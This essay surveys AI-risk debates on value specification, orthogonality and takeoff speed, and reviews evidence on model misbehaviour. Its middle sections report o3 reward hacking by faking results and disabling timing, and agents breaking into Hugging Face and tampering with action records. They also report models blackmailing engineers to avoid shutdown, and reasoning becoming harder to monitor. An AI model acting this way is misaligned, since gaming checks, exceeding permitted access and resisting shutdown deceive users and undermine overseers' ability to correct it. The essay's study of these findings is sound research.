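It is hard to program a machine to do what people mean because programmers have to put a goal into the first, fairly limited version of the system, which may not be able to work out what "what people mean" refers to. Instead they have to write some stand-in for what they want, based on their own incomplete understanding of human values. The system then improves itself or builds a successor. Eventually it can see exactly how the stand-in differs from what the programmers wanted, but by then it uses the stand-in to decide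 whether the difference matters.

Telling the system to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers would still have to write a test for which values are better before the system could help them. If the test were slightly wrong, a superintelligence would become very good at passing it.

Proponents add that a machine will probably become competent before it acquires good values. More intelligence helps with almost any goal. A system with false beliefs about engineering soon fails at engineering, which creates steady pressure to correct them, but slightly wrong values may not cause a comparable setback. Self-improvement also requires skill at programming, which doesn't make a system good at moral philosophy.

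This argument does not rule out safe AI. If programmers found a reliable way to make a system care about their real intentions, they would have solved the problem. The argument is only that a system's intelligence won't by itself solve the problem, and it succeeds as an answer to Hibbard. The AI that fills the galaxy with smiley-faces could, without contradiction, understand human happiness very well and still have a crude smile detector in its goal system.

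A proponent who gives this answer rejects the idea that the danger comes from misunderstanding, so the exchange does not meet the third condition for a shared error. It would have met all three if the proponent had replied that computers have no common sense and simply do what people tell them.

### Goals that understanding can correct

The standard answer assumes that programmers install a goal in advance and that the goal stays fixed while everything else improves. Loosemore thought this was true of only one kind of machine, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements, and a separate part holds the goals and calculates which plans satisfy them best. In his alternative, "swarm relaxation", a vast number of small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The same process handles both thinking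 and motivation. Such a system has no single goal statement that a programmer could get wrong, and a plan like the dopamine drip would conflict with a great deal of its other knowledge. By Loosemore's count, all existing general intelligences, about seven billion people, were of this second type.

In the online discussion, he defended the charge of logical infallibility by reporting that Steve Omohundro had accepted, in conversation, that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI under discussion. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AI systems would resist being turned off unless designers took special precautions. Another participant thought "goal infallibility" would be a better name, because an AI can doubt all its beliefs about the world but can judge its goal only by the goal itself. If it has a procedure for revising its goals, that procedure is its real goal. A third participant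 objected that this stretches the word "goal" too far. A program that crashes is also executing its code, but nobody concludes that it was trying to crash. Whether a system's goals remain stable depends on its architecture.

Loosemore then conceded that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the crazy behaviour he had criticised. He wasn't worried about them, because he thought such a system would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity. This is a prediction about which designs can become powerful, whereas his paper had argued that the disaster scenarios were incoherent.

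The prediction is a better argument than the charge of incoherence, but Loosemore's paper quotes a passage that counts against the prediction. Yudkowsky said that the smile-detecting AI would appear to work well during development and fail only once it was smarter than its programmers. While it was weak, pleasing people might be its easiest way to produce smiles. Its goal would not slow its learning, so its developers might see no reason to discard it.

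Loosemore's seven billion examples don't clearly support him either. Soares pointed out in his talk that natural selection shaped the human brain for a single result, the spread of genes, and produced creatures who value love, fun and good food for their own sake. People who understand this still use contraception. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection, unlike a developer, had no intentions and couldn't explain to anyone that they had gone wrong. But it does show that a flexible, context-sensitive intelligence can fail to adopt the aim of the process that produced it.

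When someone asked Loosemore what goal he would give a machine, he suggested a long, vague, generous statement about friendliness, with a warning against extremes, though he doubted that goals written as sentences would work at all. Another participant said this was close to telling the machine to "do it right". By then, the two sides agreed that a safe machine must judge well what people want and act on that judgement. Loosemore thought any design capable enough to be dangerous would do this, while his opponents thought someone would have to work out how to build it in.

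### Two meanings of "intelligent"

Russell and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of existential risk from AI, debated the question on the Munk Debates podcast in 2021. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, reports that they spent much of the debate on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really meant by an incomplete instruction. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" in one objective.

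The listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell used it for the ability to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals. He gave a similar definition in lecture slides from 2020, calling machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives, and beneficial to the extent that those actions achieve *ours*. The listener thought Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. The two should have dropped the word and asked whether a machine that was intelligent in Russell's sense but not Mitchell's would be dangerous.

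This is mostly right, and it shows what is wrong with Mitchell's argument if it is only about definitions. Refusing to call a machine intelligent doesn't make it any less able to use up the world's energy. But the listener may have been too quick to equate common sense with friendliness, since a successful con artist has plenty of common sense about what his victims mean and want. Mitchell could also have been making a claim about the world, that gathering so much energy is too difficult for any machine without the common sense to see that nobody wanted it to. If so, she and Russell did disagree, but the standard answer still applies, because a machine could see this and gather the energy anyway.

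### General and instrumental intelligence

Academic philosophers have treated the same ambiguity more rigorously. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduced the case for risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans wouldn't be able to control it. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. They thought each premise was true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading made both true.

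The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Orthogonality concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and can change them, so Müller and Cannon expected that a machine with greater general intelligence could too, which would undermine orthogonality. If the machine had only instrumental intelligence, they doubted that it would escape human control. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. They argued that this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem belongs to general intelligence.

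Müller and Cannon illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary Go-playing superintelligence. Proponents assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denied that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. He argued that all reasoning serves some goal, including stepping back to take a wider view. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but until it changed that goal, it would have no other standard to judge it by. A machine that maximises paperclips would therefore judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to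 more paperclips, which it usually would not. Häggström allowed for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does.

Häggström addressed the thoughts that never seem to occur to the Go player by distinguishing between being able to consider a statement and coming to accept it. Intelligence makes people less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. The machine likewise rejects the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", because the claim is then false. If "better" refers to some human moral code, the machine can accept the claim and carry on playing.

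Häggström acknowledged that this reasoning fails if three contested philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three are true but didn't rule it out. Even if they are, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might have reason to replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more of it. Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to agree. This seriously weakens their objection, because a machine that can revise its goals won't necessarily revise them in humanity's favour.

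But Häggström's defence has a weakness too. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. That makes final goals stable by definition, much as Mitchell's argument can make an intelligent machine safe by definition. Häggström admitted to some circularity. His answer shows what would follow if people built a machine with a rigid final goal, but not whether the machines they actually build will have one.

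### Whether competence brings the intended goals

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that great intelligence and bad goals *can* go together. Someone who accepts it could still think the combination is very unlikely. The second premise of Grace's outline, that the goals will *probably* be bad, is a much stronger claim, and no definition of intelligence can establish it. It depends mainly on whether the process that makes a system competent also gives it the goals its makers intended.

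Loosemore expected that a system with a badly flawed goal would also be too incoherent to become powerful. If he is right, failures to do what people meant should become rarer as systems improve, and those that remain should look like ordinary mistakes, which a system would correct once someone pointed them out. Most proponents expect some systems to know what people want and do something else, and to do it more effectively as they improve. Russell says on one of his slides, of an AI that maximises clicks on social media, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" In his account, the system gets more clicks partly by making its users more predictable.

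Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested an intermediate position to Häggström. A system that reflects on its goals might settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where it began, rather than keeping its original goal or arriving at the one true morality. Developers would then need to know which starting points lead to a good result and how close to one of them their training has to get, but they would not need to specify human values perfectly.

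## What language models show about understanding and caring

Loosemore and his opponents had no machine to test when they argued about whether one could know what people want and do something else. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, later made such tests possible. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what its users meant, and some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment would be. MIRI's defenders answered that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

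### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, thought this answer was incomplete. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to have trouble merely understanding human values, and he later added a disclaimer saying so at the top of the post. But he argued that MIRI had also treated value specification as hard, and that GPT-4 made it look easier.

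The claim depends on separating three abilities. A system *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of. It supplies a *usable function* if it can tell people how good an outcome is about as reliably as a person could, so that they could use its answers as the goal of another system. It is *motivated* by those values if it acts on them. An AI that understood everything but lied or kept quiet would have the first ability without the second. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards the second, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed instructions as people intended them, but he did not claim that it had the third.

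Barnett had fairly good evidence that MIRI once considered the second ability hard to achieve. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his 2017 talk, Soares described two jobs: designing a process that learns what people value, and connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions. Rob Bensinger argued at MIRI that a genie could know what people want and not care. Barnett read even this argument as a warning about an AI that pursues a badly written goal too faithfully.

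Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AI to master language only just before it became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that skill for alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language skills like GPT-4's so early. The timing seems to be the strongest part of Barnett's case. If systems can report human preferences years before they can overpower anyone, developers can use those reports in training, a possibility mostly missing from the older arguments.

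How much GPT-4 showed depends on what counts as solving value specification. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, and he thought it unreasonable to demand more. But a powerful system has to be able to optimise the specified values *safely*, and good answers to ordinary questions don't establish that it could. Suppose a rater misjudges one plan in a thousand, and a system searches a million plans for the one with the highest rating. The rater misjudges about a thousand of those plans, and the top-rated one may well be a terrible plan that the rater badly overrates. Some of MIRI's defenders made a similar point in the comments, that people's answers to questions about their values are not the same as their values. Barnett later replied that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people could use other AI tools to help them check, which may turn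 out to be right but isn't established by GPT-4's good answers.

### The dispute over the 2007 essay

Also in 2023, an animated version of Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* appeared on YouTube. Its makers presented it as the introduction to a series on the *outer alignment problem*, which is roughly another name for value specification. Their presentation shows that sympathetic readers took the essay to be about specifying goals for AI. Yudkowsky had approved their small changes to his text, but he may not have approved of how they presented it.

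In his May 2024 note on the essay, Yudkowsky objected to people citing it as proof that he or MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI. The essay was about how much information about human values a system's *preferences* would have to contain.

In a reply to a commenter called cubefox, Yudkowsky guessed that the necessary information might come to a few tens of thousands of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He used 13,333 as an example. The essay didn't say that getting them into the system would be hard, and its argument left open that people might be able to type in 13,333 answers by hand. If asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the woman in the burning building, he would have said that it obviously could.

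This was a good answer to anyone who thought he had predicted otherwise, but cubefox had made a different point, that models trained to follow instructions already fulfilled wishes as intended, at least when the wish was for a piece of text. Both cubefox and Barnett replied that they accepted the distinction between knowing and wanting, and that the models were carrying out people's intentions as well as understanding them. Barnett had also written under the note that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values.

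The participants spent much of the discussion on a claim that none of them held. Some critics outside MIRI had attributed it to Yudkowsky, who denied holding it. MIRI's defenders then answered Barnett as though he had made the same accusation, although his post said he was not making it. Barnett did something similar on a smaller scale when he read the essay as a statement of the outer alignment problem and kept to that reading after Yudkowsky rejected it. Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented the term "outer alignment" years after he wrote the essay. Barnett answered that he was using the term only as a description, and that what the essay said mattered more than what Yudkowsky had meant.

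Barnett raised a more useful question, which is how capable a system must be before the trouble should start. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have meant his warnings to apply only to systems far more capable than GPT-4. Would it count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model could do long computer tasks as well as the top 1% of people, generally followed instructions as intended, and let people shut it down or modify it? Either answer would give both sides something to look for.

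A year after his post, Barnett wrote that he had been too careless with his language and that replying to MIRI in its own terms had been a mistake. His simpler version of the point was that around 2015, many people who discussed AI safety online had worried about an AI that rigidly pursued a slightly wrong goal, and that language models usually didn't behave like that. One reviewer of the post agreed that the community had changed its mind. The reviewer wrote that in 2007 "we" thought only a superintelligence could extract human values, and that it would kill everyone before the information was any use.

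### Models that recognise their own cheating

Barnett's description fits most everyday requests, but models sometimes do things that they can tell their users don't want. The best-known evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model that METR had tested on programming and AI research tasks. One task was to write a program that performed a certain calculation as fast as possible. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, without calculating anything itself. It also disabled a mechanism needed for timing the program, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

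METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. The rate on a second collection was more than 43 times as high, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program for those tasks. METR found reward hacking in every run of one task in the second collection. It may have missed some cases.

Earlier AI systems had also cheated, but without knowing it. An AI trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, and it had no concept of a race. METR could question o3, however, and when it asked whether one of o3's cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions did match what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the cheating.

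Asking a model afterwards gives fairly weak evidence, because it might notice the problem only when someone raises it. METR's other experiment is more convincing. On one task, METR added a sentence telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the stakes were invented. METR knew of only one person who cheated in this way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for better scores.

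METR attributes this behavior to training, which rewards high scores, so models learn whatever produces them. The models earned no reward in METR's own tests, so they had presumably picked up the habit earlier. This is misalignment on a small scale, and it occurred even though o3 understood what users wanted. That counts heavily against the idea that a machine that understands people will therefore do what they want.

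o3's cheating is much weaker evidence for a coming catastrophe. METR considered it relatively benign, because o3 described openly what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes a similar view of current language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones.

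### Genies and the July 2026 incident

Some people still use the literal-instruction reading. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), security writer Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare AI agents to King Midas's wish and the sorcerer's broom. Their examples include an agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to get past a problem, and one that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They argue that these systems complete the task as stated but can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible.

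This may be what happened with the database. But another of their examples is a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests and might edit the tests instead. That is close to what o3 did, and o3 could often say that the user wouldn't want it, so a better grasp of the context wouldn't have helped much.

Schneier and Raghavan want researchers to measure a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier gives the example of a friend who goes to get you coffee and won't bring raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you never ruled these out. The measure would be useful whatever causes the gap, since users mostly want to know whether an agent will do what they meant. But an agent that misread its instructions could get the same score as one that ignored their obvious meaning. Clearer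 instructions might fix the first agent but, judging by o3, do almost nothing for the second.

Their account of a more serious incident has the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that the aim was to steal the answers to the test. About two weeks before Schneier and Raghavan's account, METR had published a report by three outside researchers who studied more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

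By then, the agents didn't need to steal answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and within hours they had found a way to generate the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to make a cheat look like a real solution. The attack grew out of that search. Schneier and Raghavan were partly right, because some agents joined the attack to look for the answers to particular tasks, but this was one of the less common reasons, according to Greenblatt's own summary (2026).

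The difference in motive matters because a literal-minded genie might well steal answers, having been told to produce an answer but not where it had to come from. But an agent that tries to disguise a cheat as a legitimate solution must have some idea of what a legitimate solution is. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent judged it malicious and did not join.

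These findings have limits. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable to analyse it. The motive they found also doesn't suggest a plan to harm people. Greenblatt reported that the agents under study only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

### Separating misunderstanding from disregard

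Developers could test the two explanations by giving an agent 100 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut. Before the agent starts, they could ask a separate copy of the same model whether the user would object to each shortcut. The agent would then do the tasks twice, the second time with an instruction not to take the shortcut.

If the problem is misunderstanding, the copy should often fail to see any objection, and the explicit instruction should stop most of the cheating. Suppose instead that the copy predicts an objection in 95 of 100 tasks, and the agent takes the shortcut in 60. In at least 55 of those 60, the model could tell that the user would object. If the agent still takes nearly as many shortcuts after the explicit instruction, misunderstanding can't be the main cause. METR found this second pattern in its experiments with o3, though it tried the different instructions on only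 one task.

An agent might also understand an instruction and then forget it. METR left one task out of its count because models kept using forbidden operations and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule. A reminder just before the agent acts would help to distinguish cheating from forgetting.

Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. With OpenAI's help, METR checked some of o3's hidden reasoning and found that it closely matched the model's visible statements about its cheating. This method may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's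 team at Anthropic is instead working on ways to inspect what happens inside a model.

### How far alignment training carries over

None of these tests would show what motivates a model that behaves well. It might only be pretending to share its trainers' goals. Researchers can get some evidence by checking whether good behaviour continues in situations unlike the ones in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of them. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI did the right thing, the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and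 with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

They matched that improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, using examples in which a *user* faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

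These results are good news for people who expect competence and good behaviour to develop together, because the models seem to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. So developers may have more influence over what a model learns from its training than the older arguments assumed, but the same examples of good behaviour don't guarantee the same values.

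Other results from Kutasov and colleagues fit the proponents' worries better. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have been falsely reassured. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would be odd if its good behaviour came from stable values. One kind of further training improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values, which suggests that a model can learn the principles better without becoming more inclined to apply them.

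Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues described the methods that worked best on particular tests. They also didn't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

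## Does an intelligence explosion have to happen overnight?

The passage that introduced the intelligence explosion gives no timescale. In a popular version of the argument for AI risk, however, an AI becomes superintelligent overnight by improving itself. Critics call this version absurd, and some proponents have defended it. The speed matters because developers can learn from tests like Anthropic's only if AI improves slowly enough for them to act on the results.

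The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good didn't say in the passage how long each round of this feedback loop would take. He also started with a machine already far beyond any human, so the passage skips the period that people now call takeoff.

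### Where the hours and days came from

Yudkowsky did the most to link the idea of an intelligence explosion to short timescales. In 2008 he debated it online with the economist Robin Hanson, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a fast, local increase in capability, meaning that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

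His main reason was that people have improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would improve the mind that makes the improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, but one who keeps using it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth.

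In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky added some causes of sudden jumps that don't depend on the loop. An AI whose planned changes would take fifty years might speed up by seizing all the poorly defended computers on the internet or by renting more computing power. Computer chips also run through billions of steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times, so the first program to think well might think very quickly. He concluded that self-improvement should either peter out or "go FOOM". It would proceed at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

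One commenter asked how Yudkowsky could allow for a takeoff of an hour or a day but rule out six months, when he had also said no mathematics could predict a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, but easier to estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth.

By December 2008, Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, had published a version of the argument that didn't require it to happen overnight. Hanson had summarised the claim as one AI growing, within roughly a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, which he put at about sixty doublings of capability. Yudkowsky replied that this much growth in a week didn't sound right except at the very end, and that the AI might need some years to reach the critical point. The next day he wrote that the core argument "does not require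 one-week speed" and would still work if the explosion took two years. Hanson said that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Later writers mostly repeated the shorter figures. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divided takeoffs into three speeds, which AI Impacts lists as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Yudkowsky's two-year version is moderate on this scale.

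Tim Urban (2015) gave the most vivid version in *The AI Revolution*, an essay on his popular blog Wait But Why. In a scenario quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, researchers work for decades before a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it produces the theory of physics that no one else has been able to find, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Leaving aside whether intelligence can be multiplied like this, that increase would take about 17 doublings, or one every five minutes.

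Proponents recommended the essay. In *Wait But Why*, a notice on the Future of Life Institute's website, Melody Guan (2015) called it a "perfect primer for the layperson". Critics did not invent the overnight version. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* that a decade or two ago people commonly discussed a small team whose system went from unimpressive to superintelligent in "days, weeks, maybe months".

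### Objections to the speed and objections to the loop

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the overnight version in a BBC interview. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he called it "preposterously ridiculous" to fear that scientists would switch on a superintelligent system and it would take over the world "within minutes". He also said there was "no question" that AI would surpass human intelligence, though he expected this to take years if not decades and to come through progressive advances. His objection answers Urban's scenario well, but it is only about speed and doesn't address Good's loop. A proponent who replied that computers think fast enough to take over in minutes would also be mistaking the overnight version for the argument itself.

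François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, aimed mostly at the loop. In a 2017 essay he described the theory he was attacking as one in which self-improving AI would "immediately leave human intelligence in the dust". But his main arguments would work just as well against an explosion that took ten years:

- Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory.
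- People design AI using books, computers and one another's work, and "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck".
- Self-improving systems are already common, and they don't explode. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and science provides tools for more science. Something else always becomes the bottleneck, and Chollet thought that science had progressed at a roughly constant rate for decades.

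In a clip from his AI Podcast interview, François Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but he thinks it is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the description that includes the word "immediately" as more or less what he had meant in 1998, when he coined the term "seed AI" for a self-improving system. Offering the two-year version instead wouldn't have helped him, because Chollet's bottlenecks count equally against it. The exchange therefore doesn't meet the second condition for a shared error.

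Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially even though any of its inputs could have been a bottleneck. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear, but blamed bureaucracy. He also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. Nobody can check that number, but it illustrates how a bottleneck can absorb most of the benefit of faster thinking and still leave a very large speed-up.

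Another objection to the loop appeared on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. In chess, additional computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. If designing machines is similar, the rate of progress might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence. Going from 1,000 units of intelligence to 2,000 would then raise the rate by about 10%, so the next doubling would take nearly twice as long. Growth would be barely faster than linear, which would contradict Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The author found such diminishing returns very plausible but said nobody could be sure.

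Hanson's objections were economic. He accepted that feedback between tools drives growth, but noted that only three bursts of it in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows, which he identified with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Above all, he doubted that the next burst would happen inside one small project. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team later demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

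Hanson also compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that outcompetes all the others, because a city works well when people get many details right, and "minds, like cities, best improve gradually". This weakens the case for a self-improvement loop as well as for a single winner, since an AI would have to find its improvements one at a time. But Hanson still expected fast change. According to Yudkowsky's summary, he thought the next big innovation would make the economy double every month. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson said there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it.

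### What "slow takeoff" means

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gave the debate a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing. He argued that somebody would therefore first build an AI that is slightly less than incredibly intelligent, and that this AI would already transform the economy.

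An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So a "slow" takeoff could take the world from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles every year in well under a decade. The French AI safety centre CeSIA warns in its textbook that Christiano's "slow" is by no means slow. Anyone who takes it to mean Bostrom's "decades or centuries" will misunderstand him badly. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

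Economic output may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform the economy. Output would then jump, and the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's definition even though engineers had seen AI improving for years.

### Ten doublings

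Suppose that AI capability takes six months to double, and that nine more doublings follow, for a total increase of about a thousandfold. "Capability" here could mean how much research an AI can do with a fixed set of computers. The total time depends on whether each doubling is quicker or slower than the one before:

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 27 months | 24 days |
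| the same time as the last | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 156 months | 31 months |

In the top row, progress accelerates throughout, as Good's loop suggests it might, but the process still takes more than two years. In the bottom row, AI also keeps improving AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the process takes 13 years.

The rows of the table differ in the *return on research effort*, or how much faster research goes once the AI doing it has improved. Toby Ord (2026) sets out the usual model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A is the AI's capability, A grows at a rate of kA<sup>r</sup>, where k is a constant and r is the return. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. The top row corresponds to an r of about 1.32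 and the bottom row to about 0.74.

In one economic model that Ord discusses, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. With a constant amount of computing hardware, doublings get shorter only if λ is larger than β. Chollet and the Princeton blog in effect argue that β is large. Yudkowsky put the question in similar terms in a 2013 report, which treated the intelligence explosion as a matter of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment".

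The example is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's keyhole. If the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes anywhere from half as long as the last to one and a half times as long, ten doublings take between one year and about 57 years. So a wide range of returns produces growth on a human timescale. For an explosion to happen overnight, the *first* doubling has to be very short. If it took six hours instead of six months, the top row would come to 27 hours. A high return therefore isn't enough for an overnight explosion. There has to be a reason for the loop to start at that pace, such as a sudden gain in computing power or a single crucial insight.

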